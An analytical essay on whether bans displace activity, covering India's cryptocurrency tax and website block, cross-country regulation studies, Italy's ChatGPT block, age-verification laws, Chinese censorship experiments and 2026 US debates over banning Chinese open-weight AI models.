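Between January and the second quarter of 2022, trading volume fell by 65% on Indian exchanges and by 74% globally. The 30% tax and banks' refusal to process payments therefore had no clear effect on this measure, although WazirX's chief executive reported a fall of 30% to 40% within weeks in April. When the TDS began in July, Indian volume fell by 78% and global volume by 20%. The Indian fall was 72% after allowing for the global decline.

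This comparison is fairly reliable because Indian exchanges were so small that the global total would hardly have changed even if all their customers had moved to foreign exchanges. It rules out the crash as an explanation, but not other problems in India in July 2022. The best estimate of the TDS's effect on domestic volume is probably between Gautam's 45% and this 72%.

Large traders were more likely to leave than small ones. According to industry data in Gautam and Sharma, a quarter as many people deposited money on Indian exchanges after July 2022 as in January, and they deposited only 8% as much. Lower coin prices probably explain some of the smaller deposits, but a tax on frequent trading should also have this effect.

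### How many users went abroad

Gautam estimated from web traffic that $3.85 billion of trading moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022. Foreign exchanges received about half of Indian visits to the six sites in the study in the three months before the budget, and 68% by October. Gautam multiplied the number of extra visitors to foreign exchanges by the average amount that a visitor traded on an Indian exchange. The estimate also includes an allowance for new users who would have joined Indian exchanges if interest had kept growing.

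The estimate implies that 78% of the trading moved before the TDS came into force, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in July. The method probably explains the mismatch. People on Indian exchanges traded far less after July, so the estimate attributed less trading to each visitor who left, even one who traded heavily abroad.

A displacement ratio calculated from these figures is very uncertain. The three estimated losses total $3.19 billion, less than the $3.85 billion that supposedly moved, which gives a ratio of 121%. Leaving out the allowance for new users reduces it to 91%. If the losses cover only the sampled exchanges, the two ratios fall to 81% and 61%. Even the lowest is well above the rough estimates for the two P2P sites in Nigeria and for the Chinese exchanges in 2017. The difference is plausible because an Indian trader could open an account on a large foreign exchange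 and pay by ordinary bank transfer through its P2P service.

The study also reports that about 1.7 million users switched to foreign exchanges, but this appears to count the same people repeatedly. The monthly numbers of extra visitors to foreign exchanges from February to October add up to almost exactly 1.7 million, while the number for October alone was about 380,000. The traffic data cover only visits from search engines, so they miss people who use an app. Visits to Indian exchanges also rose, from 433,000 in January to 676,000 in October in the smoothed data, though much more slowly than visits to foreign ones.

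Business Standard's *Indian crypto exchange trade down by Rs 32k cr* cites the app-data firm AppTweak, which put Indian exchanges' market share at 90% in January 2022, rather than half. If the higher figure is more accurate, the exchanges had many more customers to lose.

The second study, *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* (Gautam 2023), used more data and produced a higher estimate of 3 to 5 million users who had moved to foreign exchanges since February 2022. The estimate assumes that Indians would otherwise have followed worldwide trends. By comparison, CoinDCX, one of the largest Indian exchanges, had 3.9 million customers who had ever made a trade by the end of 2022.

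Gautam also compared Indians' use of domestic and foreign exchanges before and after each tax event, using weekly app data from 2019 to 2023 and monthly web traffic from 2017 to 2023. Immediately after the February 2022 budget, domestic exchanges' app downloads fell by 42%, app activity by 45% and web traffic by only 3.1%, relative to those of foreign exchanges. Over the following year, the declines ranged from 44% to 74%.

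This study's comparison group is Indians on foreign exchanges, so each person who switches counts twice, as a domestic loss and a foreign gain. If each kind of exchange had 100 users and 20 switched from domestic to foreign, domestic exchanges would have 80 users and foreign ones 120, and the estimated fall would be 40% instead of 20%. The study is good evidence that users moved, but it overstates how much domestic exchanges lost. The first study avoided most of this problem by comparing Indian exchanges with worldwide trading.

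Chainalysis's index points the same way, with India rising from 82nd place in 2022 to 5th in 2023 for trading on P2P exchanges. The index has the weaknesses of other web-traffic measures, but a jump of 77 places is unlikely to be only noise.

### The estimates of foreign trading

The most quoted figures are for Indians' total trading on foreign exchanges, which Gautam put at 3.5 trillion rupees (about $40 billion) from July 2022 to early October 2023, over 90% of all Indian trading. Only part of that trading moved abroad because of the tax, since many Indians already used foreign exchanges before it.

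The observed part of the estimate is much smaller. Between May and October 2023, Indians made P2P trades worth 111 billion rupees on Binance, 8% more than the trading volume of the Indian exchanges in the study. But people mainly use P2P trades to move rupees in and out, and they can trade many times in between. To estimate total trading, Gautam asked executives at seven Indian exchanges how much trading each rupee of P2P business represented, and the published figures imply a multiple of about six. Gautam then added two-thirds to account for other foreign platforms and applied the resulting daily rate to all 15 months.

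Some multiple is justified, but the executives who supplied this one competed with the foreign exchanges and wanted a lower tax. Without the multiple, the same data would put foreign platforms' share of the market at about 58% in those months.

The Week's *Unwelcome regulations, high taxes push more Indians to offshore crypto exchanges* (2024) reported a third estimate, 2.63 trillion rupees for December 2023 to October 2024. Taxindiaonline's *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025) gave 4.88 trillion rupees (about $56 billion) for October 2024 to October 2025 and called this an increase of 85%. The earlier figure covers 11 months and the later one 12 or 13, so the monthly average rose by between 57% and 70%.

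The 2025 estimate begins with advertisements on Binance's P2P market. For each seller, the researchers multiplied the number of completed trades by the midpoint of the seller's minimum and maximum trade amounts. This greatly exaggerated the volume, so they divided the result by 31, a factor derived from actual Binance data for May to December 2023. Gautam and Sharma had used a similar procedure, but their factor, based on data from May to October 2023, was 6.7. Such a large difference between factors based on overlapping months suggests that the method is very sensitive to small choices. Both estimates also assume that the factor stayed constant afterward.

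The claims about lost revenue are even weaker. Taxindiaonline calculates that the government missed about 363 billion rupees in tax on profits. It assumes that 10% of foreign trading volume is profitable, then applies a 30% tax to the whole value of those trades, as if the entire sale price were profit. The forecast of future growth is based on a result from Gautam and Sharma, who modeled a single market maker and found that a TDS of 0.01% would raise 32 times as much tax as one of 1%. Their model gives no reason to expect a whole country's trading to grow 32-fold.

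The industry helped with most of this research. The Bharat Web3 Association, which represents Indian cryptocurrency firms, supplied data for the 2024 study and helped to survey executives for the 2023 one. *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions* (Singh, 2025) describes the 2025 report as backed by CoinDCX. All the reports recommend a lower TDS. Estimates based on published trading volumes are the least affected by the industry's involvement, since anyone can check them, and they support a large fall in domestic trading. The totals for foreign trading involve several adjustments, some supplied by interested parties, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

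Official tax receipts provide a partial check. *2026 India Crypto Offshore Trading Statistics*, published by the tax software company KoinX, gives the finance ministry's TDS totals for each tax year (April to March). At a rate of 1%, each rupee of tax corresponds to 100 rupees of sales.

| Tax year | TDS collected, billion rupees | Implied sales, billion rupees | Sales per month |
|---|---|---|---|
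| 2022–23 (nine months) | 2.21 | 221 | 25 |
| 2023–24 | 3.63 | 363 | 30 |
| 2024–25 | 5.12 | 512 | 43 |

Taxed trading therefore grew by about three-quarters over two years. Global trading grew faster, from $1 trillion to $2 trillion a quarter in 2023 to over $7 trillion in the last quarter of 2024, according to Taxindiaonline. Indian exchanges recovered from the crash but kept losing market share. If the 2025 estimate of foreign trading is right, taxed sales were about 10% of the total, in line with the 8% to 10% in Taxindiaonline's summary.

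### The website block

In March 2023 the government extended its anti-money-laundering law to cryptocurrency businesses. They had to identify their customers and register with the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which collects reports of suspicious transactions. Many foreign exchanges that served Indians did not register.

On December 28, 2023, the government moved to block nine foreign exchanges, including Binance, and internet providers cut off the websites on January 12, 2024. Many customers got around the block. Within days, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, acknowledged that people were still reaching the sites through VPNs, according to Mint's *VPNs Skip Crypto Block Hurting Local Exchanges* (2024). He said the ministry was looking for a technical solution.

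Gautam and Sharma estimated that P2P trading in rupees on Binance fell by 5% immediately after the block, then rose to almost five times its earlier level by the end of March. Typical global volume was about 90% higher during the boom of early 2024 than in most of 2023, so rising interest could account for roughly a doubling. The rest of the increase may come from the estimation method, which uses advertised trade sizes and the fixed factor of 6.7. If sellers raised their advertised limits as prices rose, the estimate would increase even without more trade. The data suggest that the block failed to shrink P2P trading, but they are too rough to show that the block increased it.

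Some business returned to Indian exchanges. Their volume was 2.6 times higher after the block than in most of 2023, but most of that increase matched the global boom. Relative to global trading, their volume rose about 38%. Part of that gain came in the two weeks between the announcement and the block, perhaps because customers feared losing access to their money.

Most of those who came back were small customers. The number of depositors rose from 21% to 43% of its January 2022 level, but the amount deposited rose only from 5% to 11%. A blocked website may deter someone who trades a few times a year, but a frequent trader can get around it for much less than the TDS.

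### Registration and what it restored

The block also put pressure on the exchanges. Binance registered with the FIU in 2024 and resumed operations in India, according to Anantam IAS, a site for civil-service candidates. Bybit, another large foreign exchange, also registered. India was a valuable market, and registration let them serve it openly. The block may not be the only reason Binance registered, because the company had pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 to breaking money-laundering rules and had other reasons to cooperate with regulators.

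These registrations complicate a popular piece of evidence that the block failed. The Week reported that Indian web traffic to the nine blocked exchanges rose by 57% between January and October 2024, while Taxindiaonline reported that traffic to Indian exchanges rose by only 21%. But the count starts in the month of the block, when traffic was probably unusually low, and by October Binance was operating legally again. Customers who had been using VPNs could then visit the site without them and be counted as Indian visitors again, much as Chinese miners reappeared in the statistics when they stopped disguising their location.

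The 2025 report uses "offshore" for platforms that do not withhold the TDS, including some that are registered. Binance and Bybit, for example, were still offering P2P trading in rupees without withholding the tax. But registration required both to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to the FIU, so their business had moved back to a monitored channel, even though the tax office received little from it.

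Gautam and Sharma attribute 37% of Indian traffic on the ten leading foreign platforms to Binance. If Binance had the same share of the 4.88 trillion rupees, about 1.8 trillion rupees of trading took place on a registered platform. By this rough estimate, adding the 0.5 trillion on Indian exchanges would put around 43% of Indian trading in monitored channels, compared with the about 10% on which anyone withheld the TDS. Counting Bybit would raise the monitored share.

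In principle, the FIU can now see more of a P2P trade than the Nigerian authorities could. A registered exchange knows who received the coins, and an Indian bank knows who paid the rupees. Both report to the FIU, but only what looks suspicious, so it has no list of every trade. The tax office has less information because, according to Taxindiaonline, the foreign platforms do not share data on individual customers' taxes.

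### Tax policy in 2026

India's new Income-tax Act, which took effect on April 1, 2026, kept the old act's cryptocurrency tax rules, according to a legal update published by Chambers. India still has no separate law on cryptocurrency, despite several drafts. The exchanges continue to ask for a lower TDS and the right to deduct losses.

Their best argument is that a much lower rate would leave the same record of each sale. At 0.01%, a trader could sell the whole stake 200 times and have only 2% of it withheld. The government could also drop the TDS and require exchanges to send the tax office an annual statement of their customers' trades. Indonesia has instead taxed trades on domestic exchanges at 0.21% and those on foreign platforms at 1% since August 2025, which gives traders a reason to use domestic exchanges if the government can collect the higher rate.

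But the Indian government also wanted to discourage speculation, and cutting the rate enough to bring traders back would mean abandoning that goal. The 1% TDS probably did reduce speculation on Indian exchanges, where frequent trading became nearly impossible. It is doubtful that Indians speculate less overall, because so many were trading on foreign platforms by 2025.

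## Tests across countries and on other blocked services

Nigeria, China and India may give a misleading picture of what bans do. People write about these countries partly because so much of the cryptocurrency trade visibly moved elsewhere, while a ban that ended a small market would attract little attention. Currency controls in Nigeria and China also gave people an unusually lasting reason to want cryptocurrency. Studies of many countries, and of blocked online services unrelated to money, are less exposed to these problems.

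### Regulation that moved no one

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, looked for evidence that traders leave countries with strict rules and found almost none. They listed dozens of major government actions in six large markets, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and China. They matched these with price and volume records from 56 exchanges for Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies.

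Feinstein and Werbach used event studies, which estimate how much people would normally have traded around an announcement and treat any difference from that estimate as the effect of the news. Volume on a country's exchanges should have dropped if traders disliked a new rule and risen if they welcomed it. The researchers ran hundreds of versions of the test, and in nearly all of them the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

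CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dog that Didn’t Bark* (2020) describes it as surprising that cryptocurrency traders stay put, since they have no factory to relocate and can simply open an account with a foreign exchange. If even these traders stay, it argues, governments should worry less about driving business away.

Feinstein and Werbach's study is the best evidence against the idea that strict rules generally displace trading, but it has little to do with outright bans. Most of the government actions it covers concerned licensing, money laundering, taxes or the legal status of cryptocurrencies. Some were bans on trading or use, but China was the only country in the study that had closed its exchanges. In The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (2020), Feinstein and Werbach set aside the few countries with "hard bans", which they say did affect activity.

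The estimates are also very imprecise. For some of the 23 American events, the data are compatible with trading having either stopped completely or more than doubled. The test could therefore easily miss a fall as large as the one that followed India's 1% TDS.

Timing is also a problem, because an event study works best when people respond to a rule as soon as they learn of it. Indian trading collapsed when the TDS took effect, five months after its announcement, so a study of the days around the announcement would have missed it. China ordered the exchanges to close when little yuan trading was left to move.

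Businesses may also move when traders do not. Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that many issuers registered their coin offerings outside the United States because they feared its securities laws, and that exchanges serving Americans sometimes declined to list certain coins. Their results should reassure a government that wants to require exchanges to get a license or check identities, but they offer much less guidance to a government that wants to close exchanges.

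### What prices reveal about bans

News of bans moves cryptocurrency prices. *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (Auer and Claessens, 2018), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, examined 151 regulatory news events that Reuters reported between January 2015 and June 2018. In the 24 hours around an event, bitcoin's price rose by an average of 1.5% if the news was favorable and fell by an average of 3.1% if it was unfavorable. News about general bans, or about treating cryptocurrencies as securities, had the largest negative effect on prices.

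News about links between cryptocurrency and regulated finance was followed by an average fall of 6.4% over ten days. This category includes rules like Nigeria's banking ban, but only four of its 42 events concerned banks. Most were decisions about coin offerings or about listing bitcoin funds and derivatives.

A fall in the world price suggests that traders expected a ban to destroy some demand. They would have had little reason to sell if they had thought the same people would keep buying the same amount through other channels at no extra cost. Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom, lost more than bitcoin. If people had expected tighter rules to drive users toward secrecy, Monero should have gained, or at least lost less than bitcoin. But smaller coins tend to swing more widely than bitcoin, and Zcash, another privacy coin, reacted less.

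Auer and Claessens also compared the 30 days before and after each event. After bad news, the numbers of Bitcoin transfers and active addresses both fell. This seems to contradict Feinstein and Werbach, but they focused on trading inside one country's exchanges, whereas blockchain transfers are worldwide and include payments. The teams partly agree on prices, since the world price also falls after bans in some of Feinstein and Werbach's models.

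They disagree more about how easily traders can move. Auer and Claessens argue that national rules work because most people need a regulated firm to turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and may need a foreign bank account to use an exchange abroad. They cite South Korea, where bitcoin at times cost over 50% more than in the United States. This was a good argument in 2018, but P2P services on foreign exchanges had weakened it by 2022, as India's experience shows.

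The price evidence concerns news about bans rather than the bans themselves. Auer and Claessens (2020), in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, counted an event as a ban if officials called for one, decided on one or put one into effect. Prices tended to move several hours before the news came out. Auer and Claessens suspect leaks, but officials may sometimes have spoken because the market was already falling.

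### Corruption, capital controls and Nepal

Demand for cryptocurrency varies widely between countries and may be highest where governments are most tempted to ban it. In an IMF working paper, *Crypto, Corruption, and Capital Controls*, Alnasaa, Gueorguiev and colleagues (2022) compared 53 countries using a 2020 survey of 2,000 to 12,000 people in each. On average, about 10% of respondents owned or used cryptocurrency. The share was higher in countries perceived as more corrupt and in those with tighter capital controls.

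The final regression includes only corruption and capital controls, which together account for about a third of the variation between countries. It implies that usage would be about 4 percentage points higher in the most closed economy in the sample than in the most open one, if corruption were the same. The gap between the most and least corrupt countries would be about 5 points. Both estimates are only marginally significant. Corruption and capital controls also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

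The study shows why a simple comparison of countries with and without bans would mislead, though it did not test bans itself. Capital controls could give a government a reason to ban cryptocurrency, which threatens the controls, and give its citizens a reason to buy it. Countries with bans could then have more users than others even if every ban reduced use.

Alnasaa and colleagues could not confirm that the survey's respondents represented their countries' populations. When they compared the survey with four other sources, including Chainalysis's index, the country rankings correlated weakly or not at all. A country's rank in one source is therefore weak evidence that its ban failed, unless a second ranking agrees.

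Cryptocurrency transactions are illegal in Nepal, but an IMF report found that flows of stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies "grew markedly between 2019 and 2024" (quoted in Prasain, 2026, *IMF flags rising crypto adoption in Nepal despite ban, urges close monitoring*). The same sentence of the report adds that "adoption remains modest relative to peers", a qualification Prasain's headline omits.

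Growth alone is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because stablecoin use rose enormously around the world in those five years. Flows would have risen in Nepal too unless the ban had stopped almost everyone. The comparison with similar countries is more informative, and it is consistent with the ban having kept use low. But Nepal may have had fewer users for other reasons, and to find out, we would need data on how quickly use grew in similar countries without a ban. The IMF wanted Nepal to monitor the flows closely and set up a regulatory framework, which makes sense whether the ban cut use by a tenth or by half.

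### Europe's rules on stablecoins

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) provides a cleaner test, because it removed one product from sale while a near-perfect substitute stayed legal. MiCA requires stablecoin issuers to obtain authorization. The issuer of Tether, the largest stablecoin, did not apply, so exchanges stopped offering Tether to customers in the European Economic Area, many of them at the end of March 2025. Circle, which issues the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, applied and was authorized.

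Borri and Shakhnov (2026), in *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, compared trading on four exchanges that drew more than 10% of their web visitors from the EU with trading on ten that did not, over the 15 days before and after April 1, 2025. Tether volume on the four exchanges fell by about 20% relative to the other ten. USDC volume barely changed, and its share of trading in the two coins rose by about 6 percentage points relative to the other exchanges.

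The sample has only 14 exchanges, so an unusual fortnight at one or two of them could produce such a result by chance. Borri and Shakhnov therefore recalculated the shift toward USDC for all 1,001 ways of picking four of the 14 exchanges. Very few of the other choices gave an equally large shift, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The 20% fall is an average over all customers of the four exchanges, including many Americans, who could still trade Tether. If Europeans had done a quarter of the Tether trading there and had stopped completely, total volume would have fallen by 25%. Trading may therefore have fallen much more steeply among the people the rule covered. Binance also withdrew Tether from European customers but is in the comparison group, because most of its users live elsewhere. Including it there would also make the estimated effect smaller.

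Across all 14 exchanges, the rule had little visible effect. USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose from 17.7% to 18.2%, and trading in both rose strongly. Those totals cannot show whether Europeans moved their Tether trading elsewhere. The four exchanges handled about 9% of all cryptocurrency trading in the sample. If their share of stablecoin trading was similar, a 20% fall in their Tether volume was worth roughly $65 million a day, about 1% of Tether trading on the 14 exchanges. All of it could have moved to the other ten exchanges without noticeably raising their volume.

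USDC trading did not clearly rise on the four exchanges, so customers apparently did not replace each lost Tether trade with a USDC trade. Some trades may have become unnecessary, because people often hold a stablecoin only as a step between two other purchases. Others may have moved to foreign exchanges or self-custodied wallets, which the study does not track. But its results do show that exchanges complied and that compliance changed what people traded there. European customers could stay with the same exchange and use another dollar coin, which probably explains much of the contrast with China in 2017, when the yuan market collapsed.

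### The IMF and the Financial Stability Board

The IMF and the FSB wrote their joint paper of September 2023 for the G20 group of large economies, which India then chaired. India had raised concerns about cryptocurrency in poorer countries and wanted the international bodies either to address them or to recommend stronger prohibitions. The IMF and the FSB instead advised against blanket bans, as CoinDesk reports in *Blanket Crypto Bans Won’t Work, IMF and FSB Warn in Joint Paper*.

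They did accept targeted and temporary restrictions during a crisis, or while a government prepares something better, and thought poorer countries in particular might need them. But they thought such restrictions should not replace sound economic policy and proper supervision, which they called "the first line of defense".

The paper compiles existing standards and advice, so its warning that bans can drive activity into other countries is better read as a policy judgment than a new measurement. Chinese mining supports the warning well, since machines and investment moved abroad. The evidence on trading is more mixed, because much of the displaced activity stayed at home in channels that were harder to monitor. The results of Alnasaa and colleagues fit the paper's advice on economic policy, since a government that loosens its capital controls or reduces corruption may weaken demand for crypto.

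The advice is less helpful to a country that has neither sound policy nor a capable regulator. Its government has to choose between a ban it can't fully enforce and a licensing system it can't properly supervise, and international studies have not compared those two options.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Economists can often study blocked websites more precisely than cryptocurrency bans, because a block starts on a known day and they can compare the country with its neighbors. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked the AI chatbot ChatGPT over privacy concerns. ChatGPT became available again in late April, after its developer, OpenAI, responded to the authority's objections.

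In an early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

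Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which they studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the block began, and the code they proposed was accepted more often. More experienced programmers became slightly worse at routine tasks such as fixing reported problems.

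The result for beginners may reflect how often ChatGPT gave wrong answers in early 2023, or how much time people spent playing with it. Coding models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what a block would do today. The change between the two papers is also a reason for caution, because the dramatic figure depended on a rare event, the release of a program, in one group of users over two days.

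The evidence on evasion is the same in both versions. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a statistical model of the other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's scale of 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest day. They averaged 21 points higher than expected over the week, and the effect faded within days. The number of people using unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by roughly a tenth and stayed higher all week. Ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

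Kreitmeir and Raschky think the searches faded because people had found a way to reach ChatGPT. Some may also have given up or switched to another tool, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also uses OpenAI's technology and was still available. The continued use of Tor suggests that at least some people got around the ban, but Tor is a specialist tool, and a 10% rise in its use could amount to very few people compared with ChatGPT's Italian audience. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on office computers.

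*Beyond Code* (2025), a second study of the Italian block, likewise found that VPN searches rose during the block and returned to their earlier level when it ended. It also explains why evasion leads researchers to underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT. If losing it cuts a programmer's output by 20%, but half of Italian programmers keep using it through a VPN, researchers who compare Italian programmers with French ones will measure a fall of only 10%. The small effects on output could therefore mean that ChatGPT mattered little to programmers or that many of them kept using it.

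### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana began to require pornography sites to verify that visitors were adults, and more than 20 other states have passed similar laws. Adults can still use the sites after proving their age, so these laws are not outright bans. But one large site complied and another did not, which makes the laws a good test of how readily people move from a site that complies to one that does not.

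*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that passed age verification laws with a mix of states that had not, weighted so that the two groups' earlier searches matched. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site were 51% lower than in the comparison group. Searches for the main non-compliant site were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher.

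Lang and colleagues published their hypotheses and preferred method before seeing the results, which limits the temptation to pick a method because its results are flattering. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), reports 3,200 estimates from different reasonable choices of method, and these were consistent.

The 51% fall and the 48% rise are percentages of different starting amounts, so they do not necessarily cancel out. How much of the lost traffic the second site gained depends on its size before the law.

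| Searches for the non-compliant site before the law, per 100 for the compliant site | Searches lost by the compliant site | Searches gained by the non-compliant site | Gain as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 48 | 94% |
| 75 | 51 | 36 | 71% |
| 50 | 51 | 24 | 47% |
| 25 | 51 | 12 | 24% |

Lang and colleagues think the laws probably reduced total consumption, which fits the lower rows better than the first. But a displacement ratio would also have to include smaller sites and people who kept visiting the compliant site through a VPN. Someone in Louisiana who uses a VPN server in another state may be counted in the other state's search figures, which would exaggerate the fall in Louisiana, just as foreign proxy servers once made Chinese mining appear to vanish.

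In a separate analysis, Ford, of the Phoenix Center think tank, found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. That is a longer response than in Italy, where the block itself lasted only about four weeks. Ford also cites survey evidence that minors use VPNs more than adults do. If so, the laws may have been least effective with the people they were meant to protect, but search data do not record age, so they can't confirm this.

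### Free uncensored internet for Chinese students

Programmers in Italy and visitors to pornography sites already wanted what the authorities had restricted. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, instead studied people who had lived with a block for years. China blocks many foreign websites, including Google, Facebook and the *New York Times*. VPNs and similar tools are free or cost up to $25 a month, yet Chen and Yang cite an estimate that only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

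Researchers recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, nearly a fifth of whom already used a tool for reaching blocked sites. They randomly gave some of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools, which took less than a minute to set up. Nearly half of the students who received the subscription never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

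The students had been told that the company would log their browsing, so fear could explain the result. Chen and Yang doubt this, because about 77% of male and 62% of female participants (presumably of those who used the tool) visited pornographic sites with it at least once. The logging evidently didn't deter them from viewing things they might find embarrassing. But reading politically sensitive news could be more frightening than viewing pornography.

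A second part of the experiment is better evidence that the problem was a lack of interest. Chen and Yang sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, then gave them four short quizzes, paying $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students went on reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. A few dollars would not have overcome a serious fear of the police. The students had apparently underestimated what foreign news was worth to them until they read it.

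Chen and Yang used their results to model what would happen if more students had access. Free tools alone would leave censorship largely intact, because so few people would look for sensitive news or pass it on. If every student also received the encouragement, enough would read foreign news to inform the whole student population. A weak block can therefore last for years and then fail quickly if people find a reason to get around it.

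### When small obstacles are enough

A small obstacle deters people most when they have never used the blocked service or can easily replace it. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, so most Chinese users had little daily reason to seek out foreign ones. European traders who lost access to Tether could use USDC. Nigerians who wanted dollars in 2021 had no legal alternative at an acceptable price, which explains why they kept trading better than any special skill at evasion does.

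The same people can react differently when a government blocks a service they already use. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014, which led many users to get a VPN and then visit other blocked sites for the first time. Some students in Chen and Yang's study spent more time on *The Economist*'s website after they noticed in April 2016 that China had blocked it.

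Instagram's case also shows that one ban can weaken another. Most of the effort of evading a ban is in finding a tool, installing it and learning to trust it. After that, reaching another blocked service takes almost no effort. When China closed its exchanges in 2017, many investors already had VPNs for Google and Facebook. A government that blocks a popular service for a minor reason may therefore make a later, more important block less effective.

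Small obstacles also mainly deter people who have little to gain from getting around them, like the small customers who returned to Indian exchanges after the 2024 website block. If the aim is to protect inexperienced investors, a block that deters casual users may achieve most of it. But if a small number of determined people do most of the damage, the same block could halve the number of users and leave nearly all the damage in place.

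## Banning open-weight AI models

In 2026, American officials, companies and researchers argued over whether to ban open-weight AI models, especially Chinese ones. Anyone who has a copy of such a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's help, much as people who hold their own cryptocurrency keys don't need an exchange. A ban therefore has to work through the firms that publish, distribute, host or use the model.

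### The dispute over Kimi K3

US officials had already considered restrictions in 2025, when the Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A government panel later approved listing the prominent developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

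*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the best American ones. Kimi K3 cost far less to use than comparable American models, and Moonshot published its weights on July 27.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes the American reaction. Officials accused Moonshot of training a model on the output of Claude Fable 5, made by the American company Anthropic, a practice called distillation. Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have had any effect. Officials nonetheless suggested using emergency economic powers, banning Chinese models from government systems, having intelligence agencies send warning letters, and imposing disclosure requirements.

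Seventy-seven organizations had signed a letter defending open-weight models by July 24, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. More than 100 others signed later, including Google and OpenAI. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted online, warned that premature restrictions could stifle competition or "drive innovation overseas". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

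Some critics accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating one and argued that a US ban on Chinese models would miss its target "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). In its statement, Anthropic called instead for keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security suspects that a crackdown on distillation would in practice remove Anthropic's main open-weight competitors. The letter's signatories had interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models.

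### What the US government has enacted

On August 4, the White House gave the leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities but not American open-weight models, though these could come under review if their abilities jump. The tests are officially voluntary, but Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

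Congress has considered narrower bans on government use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would keep models from ten named Chinese developers, and any models derived from them, out of the Defense Department. Neither had become law by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

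In November the administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the plan as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions, and reports that officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. The committees' chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

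As of late November, the United States had no outright ban on open-weight models, so no one can measure how much activity such a ban would displace. Any forecast has to rely on how people use these models and how they responded to other bans.

### Switching off a hosted model

A government can stop a model much more easily if it runs only on servers that the developer controls. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable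 5's safeguards. It lifted them within three weeks, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

A directive to a single company had cut off every customer, including Americans it did not cover. Moonshot could not cut off every user of Kimi K3 after July 27. It could close its own paid service and stop releasing updates, but copies on other people's servers would keep working. If testers later found a dangerous ability in the model, nobody could recall those copies or force their owners to install a fix.

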